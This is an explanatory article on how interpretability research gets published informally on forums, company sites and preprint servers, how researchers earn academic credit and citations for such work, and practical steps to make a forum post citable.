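# Academic Credit and Career Incentives for Informally Published Interpretability Research

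## How interpretability research is published and how researchers earn credit

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs, often by examining the network's internals. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts testing that looks only at a model's outputs with interpretability, which aims to find out what the model has learned and what produces its behaviour. A standard example, also used in *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), is the induction head. This mechanism involves attention heads, the components through which a language model draws on earlier parts of a text. Given "ABABA", some heads locate a previous "A" while others attend to what came after it, which helps the model predict "B".

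The main article on induction heads came out in March 2022 on a website that the AI company Anthropic runs for its interpretability team. Much of the field's work has first appeared informally, as a forum post, a blog post or an article on a company's site. Informal publication here means public research output that no referee has reviewed and that is outside the preprint servers, where researchers post papers before or without peer review. It is fast and reaches people working on the same problems. Whether it helps an author get a job, a grant or a permanent university post depends on who is judging, and many evaluators are used to refereed papers.

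### The forms of publication

The table lists the usual forms from the least formal to the most formal. The times are typical ones, and individual venues differ.

| Form | Who checks it beforehand | Time to appear | Permanent identifier | In Google Scholar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Moderators, mainly for new users | Immediate, or up to three days on the Alignment Forum | None; a web address | Not as a rule |
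| Personal blog post | Nobody but the author | Immediate | None; a web address | Not as a rule |
| Lab thread article | The company's own staff, sometimes invited outsiders | Whenever the company chooses | Usually none; a web address | Uneven |
| Preprint | Volunteer moderators, for scope and form | Usually a few days | arXiv number and DOI | Yes |
| Non-archival workshop paper | Workshop reviewers, often briefly | Some weeks | Often only a page on a reviewing site | Often |
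| Archival conference or journal paper | Referees and an editor or programme committee | Several months or longer | Entry in the proceedings or journal, often with a DOI | Yes |

Most of the relevant forum posts are on two linked sites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a general discussion forum with a large AI section. The AI Alignment Forum is for research on alignment, the problem of making powerful AI systems act in line with human values. It opened in beta in July 2018 and officially that October, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. The same team runs both sites, but the AI Alignment Forum is much harder to post on. About 50 to 100 members could post there without review, according to its 2021 Q&A, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* Anyone else's submission goes into a queue. According to the forum's guidance for non-members, they will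 get a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation if the post is rejected. Whether or not it is accepted, the post appears immediately on LessWrong, where its author can keep editing it.

The forum's founders chose this design over a journal because they wanted immediate publication, easy linking and what they called distributed rating of quality, meaning votes by readers. They compared this voting to peer review, but the comparison holds only in part, because voting happens after publication and voters don't have to check a method or rerun an experiment. Comments can be as thorough as a referee's report, but no one has to write them.

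A personal blog post has even less around it: the author decides that it is ready, and it is public.

A lab thread is a series of research articles that an AI company's team publishes on its own website. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread is the best known. The interpretability company Goodfire also publishes research on its site, including *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, which takes up a method from Anthropic's thread. Colleagues may check such articles closely before publication, but outsiders usually can't tell how closely. Outside experts sometimes comment too. For a long article of July 2026, Anthropic invited several to respond in public and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of them, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), report in *Does Claude possess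 a conscious global workspace?* that the article was still changing while they discussed it with one of its researchers, partly in response to their queries. This comes close to refereeing, except that the company picked the experts and no editor could reject the article.

Preprints in this field go to arXiv, a free server that Cornell University hosted until it became an independent nonprofit in July 2026. Its moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in their subjects. They check that a submission has the form of a scholarly paper, belongs in its category and contains original research, but they do not referee it. They may decline course projects or research proposals. Anyone submitting to a subject area for the first time also needs an endorsement from an established author, a policy that changed in January 2026 according to arXiv's *latest news* page. Under the timetable in *Availability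 of submissions*, a paper that reaches arXiv before 14:00 US Eastern time on a Tuesday is normally public at 20:00 the same day, unless moderation delays it. It then receives an arXiv number, which later versions keep, and a DOI (digital object identifier), a code that still points to the work if its web address changes.

A workshop is a short meeting on one topic, usually attached to a large conference. Most machine learning workshops are non-archival, which means that a paper presented there, and perhaps posted, doesn't count as finally published and can still be submitted to a conference or journal. An archival publication is a refereed paper in permanent proceedings or a journal, and it normally cannot be published again elsewhere. But BlackboxNLP, the main workshop for interpretability in natural language processing (NLP), publishes archival papers in its own proceedings, so authors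 need to check each workshop's rules before submitting.

Readers in the field distinguish sharply between refereed and unrefereed work. Barez and colleagues colour every citation in their survey by its review status, with one colour for books and refereed conference and journal papers and another for preprints, technical reports, workshop papers and blog posts. An author who turns a blog post into a preprint therefore gains a DOI and a place in the indexes, but the work keeps the same colour. Barez and colleagues add that the second colour does not mean lower quality, since some of this work comes from leading organisations and may have had substantial internal review, but they still ask readers to treat it with caution.

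### Conferences in the place of journals

In most sciences, researchers present work in progress at conferences and earn credit for the journal articles that follow. In machine learning, the main conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, send full-length papers to referees, reject most of them and publish the rest as final versions. The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) do the same for research on language. Both fields have journals, but many researchers build a whole career with few or no journal articles.

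arXiv's own rules reflect this. Since October 2025 its computer science section has taken survey articles and position papers only after peer review, and *Attention Authors* (2025), the notice announcing the change, accepts a conference's review as readily as a journal's. A chemist or historian on a university committee may not know the convention, and could take a list of conference papers for a list of talks.

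Conference schedules also affect how soon a paper is formally published. Each conference has a fixed submission deadline, typically once a year, and decisions take several months. An author who misses a deadline or is rejected tries the next suitable conference, so a result can be public as a preprint for a year or more before it appears in any proceedings.

### How the venues changed

Researchers were studying the internals of language models and publishing the results in conventional academic venues before informal venues mattered. The BlackboxNLP workshop first met in 2018, and ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference in 2020.

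The informal tradition began with the Circuits thread, a series of articles on image-recognition networks that Chris Olah and other researchers at OpenAI published in the online journal Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for this approach, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a network, much as a programmer might reverse-engineer a compiled program. Descriptions of the series differ on whether it was formal publication. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the articles blog posts, while Distill described itself as an academic journal. Distill had peer reviewers, an ISSN (the serial number of a periodical), DOIs and a listing in Google Scholar, though it allowed some invited content to run without review.

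Distill then stopped taking submissions. Several of the Circuits researchers had moved to Anthropic, and in December 2021 they started the Transformer Circuits Thread. According to the *Transformer Circuits Thread* page, they believed interactive articles suited the subject and would previously have sent them to Distill, but since that was no longer an option, they made a website.

A community grew around this work and the AI safety forums, largely apart from the NLP researchers who were asking similar questions. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that until mid-2023 this community shared most of its research on blogs, on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack chats and at invitation-only workshops, and seldom on arXiv or in academic venues. Some members argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. This history comes from two academics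 on the NLP side who cite many examples but did not count papers, so "most" is their judgement. One exception was *Toy Models of Superposition*, Anthropic's thread article on how networks pack many concepts into few neurons, which appeared on both arXiv and the website in September 2022.

From 2023, members of this community turned more deliberately to general machine learning conferences, and in 2024 ICML hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability. The older venues also continued.

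Anthropic's thread now includes very different kinds of work. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's feed, lists six entries between April and early July 2026. Three are full research articles, including Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), on which Dehaene and Naccache commented. One presents a visualisation tool, and two are short updates. In the June update, published in *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) report work from a fellowship programme and ask readers to treat the contents like preliminary results that a colleague describes for a few minutes at a lab meeting. A citation that gives only the thread's name therefore gives an evaluator very little information about how finished the work is. Some articles are also posted elsewhere later. Lindsey posted *Emergent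 Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) to arXiv in January, after the study had appeared on the thread the previous October.

### What counts as credit

Scientists publish partly to be recognised, and employers and funders use that recognition when choosing between applicants. Informal publication is better for earning some kinds of recognition than others.

Priority is recognition as the first to make a result public, and it requires a dated record. An arXiv number works well because it shows the month in which arXiv announced the paper, and nobody can backdate it. A forum post also has a date, but its author can keep editing it, so the date is weaker evidence of what the post originally contained. Even a reliable date helps little unless later authors look for it. Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, credited activation patching (copying internal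 activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes) to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its use on neural networks to two papers from 2020. Those two were ordinary academic papers, so formal publication had not protected their claim to priority.

Evaluators often look at a researcher's citation totals, usually in Google Scholar. Its guidelines say that it includes websites made up primarily of scholarly articles, including technical reports and preprints. A general discussion forum does not fit that description, but researchers still cite posts. The "logit lens", a way of reading off a model's provisional prediction at each of its layers, comes from a 2020 post by a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist, and it is now a standard tool. The credit went to a pseudonym, so it helps in a job application only if the author is willing to claim that name.

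Author lists show who did the work. In machine learning, the first author has usually done the largest share and the last is often the senior researcher, but researchers increasingly state their contributions explicitly. Barez and colleagues mark two people as core contributors and five as senior advisors, and list everyone else alphabetically. Saphra and Wiegreffe declare equal contributions and say they chose the order of their names for aesthetics. Individual contributions are hard to see in a long list. Goodfire's replication article, for example, cites Anthropic's main paper on circuit tracing with 27 names. The venue also affects credit. Distill advertised itself as neutral ground for joint work, in contrast to a personal website, where outside contributors might get less credit. The same could happen on a company's site if readers mainly associate the work with the company.

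Reputation is what other researchers think of someone's work, and it spreads through reading, talks, conversation and letters of recommendation. A series of good forum posts can build it quickly among the forum's readers, but it does not spread well beyond them. To show ability to evaluators outside their own community, researchers need a legible credential, which is evidence of ability that those evaluators can recognise and compare. The usual one is a paper at a well-known conference.

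In hiring, a specialist can read a candidate's work and ask about it, so reputation and the quality of a single project may be enough. Grant reviewers want signs that applicants will finish what they propose, so a record of completed and clearly attributed projects helps. In a tenure case, a university decides whether to give a professor a permanent post. The case passes through people increasingly far from the specialty, who rely more on refereed papers, citation counts and letters from outside experts. Priority indirectly affects all three decisions, because the person recognised as first tends to receive the citations and the praise in the letters.

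AI companies, fellowships, funders and university committees make most of these decisions in interpretability. Companies such as Anthropic and Goodfire hire researchers, and their interpretability teams also publish informally. Fellowships offer a period of paid or supervised research, often to people without a doctorate. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe one fellowship, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), as a key point of entry since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. Funders pay for projects or for a researcher's time. Saphra and Wiegreffe also report that charities linked to the effective altruism movement had given millions of dollars to mechanistic interpretability by 2024. University committees admit doctoral students, appoint faculty and award tenure, and may have no members who have read the Alignment Forum.

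## Choosing where to publish an interpretability result

Choosing one of these forms rarely rules out the others. A forum post can become a preprint, which can go to a non-archival workshop and later to a conference. An author therefore mostly decides where to start and how far to go, based on who needs to see the result, how finished it is, who will next evaluate the author, and how many hours each form takes. Conferences and journals publish their rules, but advice on which form to choose comes mainly from the experience of individual researchers and editors.

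*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) orders the options by effort and size of readership. A private document shared with a few trusted people has the smallest readership, followed by a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, an arXiv paper, and a conference paper. Hobbhahn and Chan consider arXiv the minimum for recognition in academia, where a blog post usually doesn't count as research, however good it is. Readership doesn't always follow this order. Neel Nanda's work on grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples later learns a general solution, circulated widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

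Readers also expect more evidence from a paper than from a post. In *Blog Posts and Research Papers*, Irpan (2018) explained why a popular post on the failings of deep reinforcement learning (training networks by trial and error) had not been a paper. Irpan wanted videos and a looser style, but the main reason was the burden of proof. Readers expect papers to be careful and comprehensive, which makes it hard to speculate in them, but will accept a reasoned opinion on an unsettled question in a blog post. By that standard, a puzzling observation about one model is ready for a post long before it is ready for a paper. But a claim that a new method beats existing ones needs proper comparisons in either format.

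### Four kinds of output

In 2025, Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described four kinds of public output in advice to newcomers. A blog post is the simplest. An arXiv paper is much more legible to outsiders and, in Nanda's view, takes little extra effort once a good post exists. A workshop paper adds peer review but is much easier to get accepted than a conference paper. A conference paper also takes a fair amount more work, and Nanda suggests writing it with someone who knows the academic conventions.

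Nanda thinks people overestimate how good a paper must be for arXiv and workshops, and that a project is worth turning into a paper if it taught its author something interesting. Practice projects of one to five days are an exception, because learning to run experiments matters more at that stage. It makes sense to start writing for the public once projects last a week or two and some of them go well.

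This advice comes from one influential mentor and employer, Nanda, who has no doctorate and admits to a bias against academic publishing. It is therefore a better guide to AI companies and fellowships than to universities. Nanda says that mechanistic interpretability researchers care less about peer review than researchers in most academic fields, but still thinks a conference paper is a good target for a beginner who needs credentials.

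The impact of research often takes years to become visible, so ICLR's organisers describe acceptance as an intermediate signal of quality that institutions use when they allocate jobs, tenure and grants. The signal is noisy. Nanda points to a NeurIPS experiment which suggested that an independent committee would have rejected half of the papers chosen as spotlights, a distinction for the better accepted papers.

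The odds are also poor for newcomers without an experienced co-author. About 20% of submissions to ICLR in 2026 had no author on the programme committee, which includes the reviewers. The conference rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers that had such an author. Reviewers could not see authors' names, and many of the papers were plainly of low quality or AI-generated, so these figures don't show that inexperience itself counted against anyone. The organisers say that many other papers in this group were excellent and were accepted.

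In response to growing submission numbers, ICLR 2027 limits each author to one paper on which no author has previously published at a major machine learning conference or journal. ICLR also makes rejected papers public, with their authors' names, when reviewing ends. A newcomer who submits a half-finished paper just to get comments therefore uses up their only submission for the year and ends up with a public rejection.

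### Distill's attempt to win credit for web articles

Distill, the online journal that published the Circuits thread, tested whether a journal could earn academic credit for web articles. Its founders believed that explanations, interactive articles and visualisations suffered because institutions did not regard them as real scientific publications. They reasoned that if a journal published such work, authors would benefit from the ordinary academic incentives and more people would produce it. Distill had an ISSN, DOIs and a Google Scholar listing for this reason.

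Distill also followed the academic convention against publishing the same work twice. Its editors wanted it to count as a primary publication and worried that readers would mistake its articles for blog posts accompanying arXiv papers. According to Distill (2018), they therefore considered only articles that differed substantially from anything formally published elsewhere, and were wary of work that had already appeared informally. Authors had to choose Distill instead of other venues.

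By August 2018, a little over a year after its formal launch, Distill had published 12 papers and attracted more than a million unique visitors. Its papers averaged 23 citations in Google Scholar. The editors calculated that this would put Distill in the top 2% of indexed journals, but they called the comparison somewhat unfair because a journal that publishes very little can more easily limit itself to high-impact papers.

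The editors found it much harder to keep up with the work. Few researchers had the design skills for this kind of article, so the editors, all volunteers with other jobs, helped authors with diagrams, writing and structure. In 2018 they estimated that this took 20 to 80 hours per article. They later recalled spending more than 50 hours on some of the early ones, about as much work as writing a short article of their own. It was also awkward for an editor to spend weeks helping an author and then have to accept or reject the article. Some authors offered their editors co-authorship, which would have rewarded the work but created a conflict of interest. Critics already complained that Distill published too many articles by its own editors, and the editors turned down several that they believed readers would have valued.

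In July 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year hiatus that they might extend indefinitely, saying they no longer believed the journal's founding theory. Distill (2021) gave two reasons. First, publication in a journal like Distill did not much affect how seriously most institutions took unconventional work. More liberal institutions would take a high-quality article seriously wherever it appeared, while more conservative ones were not swayed by journal publication. Second, the main obstacle for authors was the great effort and unusual combination of scientific and design skill that the articles required, which a journal could not change, rather than the lack of a venue. The editors recommended self-publication for most articles. For joint work, they suggested giving each article its own website so that it would not seem to belong to one author's institution.

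The editors based this on their own dealings with authors and institutions, not on a survey of hiring or tenure committees. As exhausted volunteers, they may also have judged their project harshly. Still, they had every reason to want the theory to be true. Nanda similarly called Distill a major effort to influence academia that had basically failed, in 2023, even though its papers were better and more interesting than conference papers. A DOI and an index entry make an article easier to find and cite, but they are unlikely to persuade an evaluator who doubts the format, so it is more useful for an author to find out in advance which kind of institution will judge the work.

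### Newer venues

Bubeck, Dobre and colleagues, who founded ICLR's blog post track, argued in *Blog Posts as Conference Contributions* that scientific blog posts were useful but earned little recognition, so mainly established researchers and large companies were in a position to write them. They proposed that the conference referee posts and publish the best. The track first ran in 2022.

The ICLR blog track's organizers made several choices with the journal Distill in mind. They accepted only simple web pages because they did not want authors to spend 100 hours or more on interactive graphics. They tied the track to a large conference because they believed Distill's independence had limited its reach. Unlike Distill, which published new research, the track required each post to discuss a paper that ICLR had already published, and authors could not write about papers from their own institution.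 Reviewers, who did not know the authors' names, looked for clear explanation, new insight and attempts to reproduce or extend the experiments.

ICLR has widened the scope of its blog post track. The 2024 *Call For Blogposts* invited posts on recent work from any leading venue, and the 2026 call added new perspectives on existing techniques and accounts of research ideas that the author had tried without success. Authors may not use a post to advertise their own or their lab's earlier papers. If a post is accepted, its authors can present a poster at the main conference. The track therefore suits someone who has failed to replicate a published interpretability method or has found a simpler explanation for its results, but it is a poor fit for someone announcing a new method. The 2026 deadline fell in early December 2025, with decisions in late February, so authors need to plan around it as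 they would for a conference paper.

Two newer venues come from the alignment community. ILIAD, which organises conferences on mathematical approaches to alignment, started a proceedings series to connect the Alignment Forum with academia. The first issue contained nine workshop papers, and ILIAD took submissions for a second issue in 2025. In September 2026, a sister project, the Alignment Journal, began inviting selected authors to submit, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

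The Alignment Journal resembles Distill. It is a web-first publication that plans to have DOIs and a serial number so that academics can get credit for their articles. Its founders hope to avoid one of Distill's problems by paying for the labour, and their published plans propose roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper for reviewers. One reviewer will also write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. Payment may get papers reviewed on time, but it won't make a sceptical tenure committee recognise a new journal that has had no time to build a reputation.

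Most interpretability results would not qualify for the Alignment Journal, which wants claims that would still matter if any particular model or dataset were deleted. It expects to reject without review any interpretability paper that reports findings about a model but makes no formal claim about what such findings can establish. A proof about when a method of finding circuits can be trusted might qualify, but a description of one circuit in one model would not. The journal is archival and requires authors to have a preprint on a standard server.

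### The dispute over peer review

In 2023 David Krueger, a machine learning academic who works on AI safety, urged safety researchers outside universities to write up their work properly and submit it to machine learning venues. The post gave a stylised account of a few conversations from the previous year, in which such researchers said they could just talk to each other, didn't know how to write papers for those venues and were too busy to learn. Krueger replied that they were failing to reach people they had never met, some with valuable expertise, at a time when machine learning researchers were becoming more interested in safety. Krueger also argued, more cynically, that leaving work unpublished protects its author from competition, because anyone who wants to build on it has to come and ask. Several readers objected that anyone can follow a link to a forum post, and that people avoid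 academic publishing simply because it takes time.

Others supported Krueger from their own experience. One had shown forum posts to people in machine learning. Some of them had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that, and others said the argument was too loosely connected to code and mathematics for them to judge, or even to call wrong. A machine learning researcher complained that academic papers often aim to impress reviewers, but found research on LessWrong even harder to understand. Another complaint was that forum authors sometimes duplicated work by reinventing ideas that existed in other fields under different names, which a referee from the right field might have noticed.

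The most detailed objection came from someone who had worked on alignment full time for two years without publishing a refereed paper about it. This critic argued that aiming for a machine learning conference would at least halve the amount of useful research for some people and projects, especially if it influenced what they chose to work on. The critic had reached many neuroscientists by other means and believed papers would have reached fewer. Another participant, who had moved from neuroscience to publishing on LessWrong, preferred the forum because comments there are quick and public, while experts mostly discuss journal articles in private.

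In reply, one of Krueger's supporters pointed out that few researchers promote their work as energetically as the critic, who also had a PhD. Early-career researchers without a PhD struggle to be taken seriously unless their record is easier for others to assess.

All this testimony is from people who cared enough to join the discussion, and much of their disagreement comes from their different circumstances. Refereed publication is most burdensome for established researchers whose subject has no natural venue, and most helpful to newcomers whose work already resembles a machine learning paper. Interpretability is usually closer to the second case. Hobbhahn and Chan consider it better suited to academic venues than other safety research because it is less speculative and overlaps with established fields. Several of Krueger's supporters were also content with arXiv, which offers wider readership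 and an incentive to write clearly without the burden of review, but no referees' comments.

In the same year, critics of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, wanted it to engage more with the wider machine learning community. Nanda replied that he thought seriously aiming for academic publication took more than 10–20% of a project. One of the critics agreed that it could take 10–20% to turn a rough draft that close collaborators understand into a peer-reviewed paper, but said that most of this time made the work clearer and more rigorous. The critic estimated that no more than 5% of the project was pure waste, such as changing the page layout or running an experiment with a predictable result to satisfy a reviewer.

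These estimates are two people's impressions rather than logged hours, and they may not capture Nanda's main concern. Researchers who want to please reviewers may choose different questions and present the answers differently. Nanda decided to submit the grokking paper only after doing the research, which limited this problem. Even then, the authors had to reshape the narrative considerably, and Nanda regretted that the term "progress measures" ended up in the title. It is safer to settle the research question before thinking about the venue.

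### Results that may need a smaller audience

Some researchers worry that a better understanding of neural networks will help companies build more powerful ones before anyone can make them safe. Hobbhahn and Chan found little sign that interpretability had done so by 2023, but they knew of two papers on improving AI capabilities for which Anthropic's work on induction heads was a core motivation. They recommend that authors publish their work widely unless it has high potential for such use, in which case they should first show it to a few trusted people and organisations. A fundamental insight into how networks store information might need this caution, while another example of a known type of circuit almost certainly doesn't. Authors can't reliably withdraw an idea once it is on the internet, so they should ask someone more senior if they are unsure.

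The researchers whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted disagreed about publication policy. Nate Soares ideally wanted interpretability researchers to share results freely among themselves but not with the wider world. Stephen Casper observed that many techniques for making networks more interpretable also make them perform worse, and suggested that work too dangerous to publish may be better not done at all. Nanda made a similar point about harmful research but opposed secrecy because the field needed to grow. One reader added that so few people worked on interpretability, compared with capabilities, that publishing was likely to help safety more. Hobbhahn, Chan and Nanda agreed that a beginner's first project without a mentor is very unlikely to do serious harm, and that the beginner shouldn't worry much.

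### An example: a student with 100 hours

Suppose a student has spent 300 hours identifying a mechanism in a small language model. The result is solid, and the student has described it in a LessWrong post. The student has 100 hours left and could use them to write a second post, a preprint or a workshop paper.

In a hundred hours, or two and a half working weeks, a student can run a small follow-up experiment and write a post about it. This is the best choice if the next person to judge the student is a potential mentor who reads the forum, particularly if comments on the first post raised a question the student can answer. A second post adds little for an evaluator who doesn't read forum posts.

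By the 10–20% estimate, a preprint would take 30 to 60 hours of additional work. A first paper is likely to take longer, so the student might plan to use all 100 hours. The budget below is illustrative and assumes that the code works and the main experiments don't need repeating.

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Compare the result with simpler explanations and add randomly chosen examples | 35 |
| Search the literature and describe related work | 15 |
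| Rewrite the text and redraw the figures | 25 |
| Get comments from two or three researchers and revise | 10 |
| Find an arXiv endorser, format the paper and submit it | 5 |
| Cut the paper to a workshop's page limit | 10 |

The last line is short because a preprint and a non-archival workshop paper can share most of their text. The workshop adds a deadline, some reviewers' comments and a chance to meet people in the field. Travel may be expensive, and the Alignment Journal points out that workshops filter poorly for quality and don't provide a formal publication for career purposes. But workshops are intended for work at this stage, and ICLR's *Call for Workshops* for 2027 describes them as informal places to discuss work in progress. The 2027 workshops will take place in San Francisco on 29 and 30 April. For 2026, ICLR encouraged each workshop to accept very short papers and required organisers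 to send decisions by 1 March.

A student who will soon apply to doctoral programmes should usually post the preprint first, because it doesn't depend on a reviewer's decision and the application can link to it. The workshop version can follow. But if the deadline for a suitable workshop is two weeks away, the student should write the short paper first and expand it for arXiv afterwards. A full conference paper can wait until the student has comments on the preprint and perhaps an experienced co-author who has contributed to the work.

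The student should begin with the comparisons in the first line of the table. If a simpler explanation accounts for the result, the student will still have about 65 hours to write a second post explaining what went wrong, which could also suit ICLR's blog post track if the conference runs it again.

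## Citing informal work and making it citable

An author who builds on a forum post can cite it like any other source, by giving its author, title, year and web address. The citation shows readers where the idea came from, but it adds to the post's citation count only if an index such as Google Scholar finds the reference and matches it to a record of the post. The main conferences publish rules on what authors should cite, and Google and Semantic Scholar have published descriptions of how their indexes work, but one often has to infer how an index treats a particular post.

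### From a reference list to a citation count

Most machine learning authors store their sources in BibTeX, a plain-text format with a labelled field for each detail, which software turns into a reference list. BibTeX has standard entry types for journal articles and conference papers but none for forum posts. Authors tend to use a miscellaneous type instead, and different authors may give the venue as "LessWrong", "AI Alignment Forum" or "blog post", or leave it out.

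A citation index has to identify a paper's references from the finished paper. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) describes how Semantic Scholar, a free academic search engine that the Allen Institute for AI launched in 2015, does this. Its software extracts the text from a paper's PDF, finds the bibliography and splits each entry into its parts. It then compares the entry's title and authors with those of the papers in the database, allowing for small differences, and records a citation if it finds a match. In January 2023 the database held about 205 million papers and 2.4 billion citations.

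A citation database can miss a citation of a post for several reasons. It cannot match the citation if it has no record of the post, and it may fail to match it if the post's author has changed the title or the citing paper uses a nickname instead of the full title. It may also not recognize a link in the middle of a sentence as a citation. According to Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters*, references should appear under a standard heading such as "References", each as a formal citation without commentary.

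Much of the discussion of a forum post takes place in other forum posts, which link to it rather than cite it formally. Google Scholar doesn't normally index those posts, so it doesn't count their links. A post can therefore influence a lot of later work on the forum and still have hardly any recorded citations.

### What the two indexes include

Google Scholar's main requirement is that a site consist primarily of scholarly articles, but it also sets technical requirements. Each article needs its own web address, and visitors must be able to read at least the whole abstract without signing in, clicking or scrolling. The page should give the title, the first author's full name and the year in tags that software can read. If any of these is missing, Google Scholar ignores the tags and tries to work out the details from the page's layout. A one-word pseudonym may not count as a full name. According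 to Google Scholar's *Search Help*, the index usually leaves out documents without a title or an author.

The rule about separate addresses affects the short reports in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, which the thread's index page describes as collections of small updates, because Google cannot effectively index several abstracts on one page. A researcher whose result appears in an update may therefore have no entry for it and be able to point only to citations of the whole collection.

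Google Scholar can list a much-cited post even if it hasn't found the post online. It labels such entries "citation", meaning that other scholarly articles refer to the work. The entry has no link to follow, and references with different wording may end up under separate entries.

Semantic Scholar draws on more than 50 sources, including arXiv, publishers, the DOI registration agency Crossref and its own web crawler. Its *Frequently Asked Questions*, archived in July 2023, list journal articles and preprints as the main focus. Authors who had claimed their profile page could submit a link to a public PDF, though processing took about two weeks and could fail. A post might therefore be indexed as a PDF even if its web page was not.

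The same document warns that Semantic Scholar's totals may differ from those on other sites because its coverage differs. It also advises against using Semantic Scholar's h-index to assess or compare researchers. A researcher's h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of their publications have at least *h* citations each. Both figures are likely to be too low for someone whose main work is a set of posts.

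Unindexed work also reaches fewer readers. A former research consultant who compiled evidence summaries for companies and governments recalled almost always excluding anything not indexed by Google Scholar or a publication repository.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often machine learning papers cite blogs or forum posts. In the nearest research, *Practitioner-generated blog posts as evidence for software engineering research* (2021) reports a survey of researchers' attitudes to using working programmers' posts as evidence, a practice some in that field find contentious. A count for machine learning would have to start from the papers' own reference lists, because an index that leaves out most posts would also miss many citations of them.

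### Three cases

The works in the table are all widely used in interpretability, but their authors published them in different ways.

| Work | Where it appeared | Usual form in the text of a paper | Lasting identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The logit lens post | LessWrong, August 2020 | nostalgebraist, 2020 | None |
| *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* | Transformer Circuits Thread, December 2021 | Elhage et al., 2021 | None |
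| *Towards Monosemanticity* | Transformer Circuits Thread, October 2023 | Bricken et al., 2023 | None |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | Transformer Circuits Thread and arXiv, September 2022 | Elhage et al., 2022 | arXiv number and DOI |

Academic papers cite the logit lens post even though its author is pseudonymous. Saphra and Wiegreffe's paper in the refereed BlackboxNLP proceedings, for example, cites it alongside two conventional papers from 2022 and 2024. But the post's full title is "interpreting GPT: the logit lens", and it is also on the Alignment Forum, so reference lists vary in the title, venue and address they give.

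In 2023 Nora Belrose and colleagues posted a paper on the tuned lens, an improved version of the logit lens, which was introduced in a blog post. The tuned lens trains a small correction for each layer because the logit lens gives unreliable results on some models. The paper is a new work by different people, so an index should not pool its citations with those of the post. Later researchers who use the tuned lens may cite only the paper. When other people write up and extend an idea from a post, the post's author gets a citation from their paper but may miss many of the later ones.

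The two articles that appeared only on Anthropic's thread are easier to cite. Each ends with a suggested BibTeX entry that lists the authors and gives "Transformer Circuits Thread" as the journal, so most citing papers describe the articles the same way. The site also fits Google's main test better than a forum does, since it mostly contains research articles. But an evaluator who sees the thread's name in place of a journal's may assume that the thread has referees. The index page labels the 2021 article a paper and some other items notes, but reference lists don't usually show these labels. The citations also depend on Anthropic keeping the pages in place, or redirecting readers if it moves them.

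*Toy Models of Superposition* is available both as an interactive article and on arXiv, which gives readers a conventional reference to cite. Having two versions need not split the citation count. According to Google Scholar's *Publisher Support*, the index groups the versions of a work and collects the citations to all of them. Semantic Scholar also tries to merge duplicates. Kinney and colleagues explain that its software first groups records with similar titles, then compares details such as abstracts, authors and venues.

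The versions of *Toy Models of Superposition* are easy to group because they share a title. A post and a paper with different titles are harder to group, especially if the paper has gained co-authors and a new abstract. Citations of the post may then stay under a separate entry or disappear from the author's total. An author who expects to turn a post into a paper can reduce this risk by choosing a title that suits both.

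### Making a post citable

Authors can prevent most of these problems in an afternoon, preferably before other people start citing the post.

1. Choose one permanent address. If the post is on two sites, say which version to cite, and redirect the old address if it ever moves.
2. Put the date and a version number at the top, and list any later changes to the results. Readers can then say which version they used.
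3. Name all the authors in the form they use on their papers. An author who prefers a pseudonym should use the same one everywhere.
4. Add a suggested citation in BibTeX, so that citing authors don't each invent their own.
5. Save a copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which records the date of each copy. It gives readers something to consult if the site closes, and the post's author cannot quietly change it.
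6. Deposit a PDF in a repository that issues DOIs. Zenodo, which the physics laboratory CERN runs, and OSF, from the nonprofit Center for Open Science, are both free. Zenodo issues a DOI for each version and another that covers all of them.

A suggested citation for the student's post from the earlier example might look like this:

```
@misc{doe2026copying,
  author       = {Doe, Jane},
  title        = {A Copying Mechanism in a Small Language Model},
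  year         = {2026},
  month        = nov,
  howpublished = {LessWrong},
  note         = {Version 2, 14 November 2026},
  doi          = {DOI from the repository},
  url          = {permanent address of the post}
}
```

A second pair of braces around a pseudonym of more than one word stops BibTeX from treating the last word as a surname.

The PDF should look like a paper, with the title in large type, the authors directly below it and a list of references at the end. According to Google Scholar's guidance for individual authors, its crawler should normally find such a file within several weeks if they put it on their own website and link to it from a publications page. The file must be no larger than 5 MB and contain searchable text. Corrections to an existing entry usually take six to nine months or longer, so authors benefit from checking the names and title before uploading.

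A DOI doesn't guarantee a place in either index. Zenodo, for example, registers its DOIs with DataCite, not Crossref, so a deposit there won't reach Semantic Scholar through Crossref. Authors should check both indexes for their title after a few weeks. A repository may also accept work that arXiv turns away. When arXiv rejected a PDF version of one researcher's series of forum posts, the researcher put it on OSF instead.

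### What authors owe to earlier informal work

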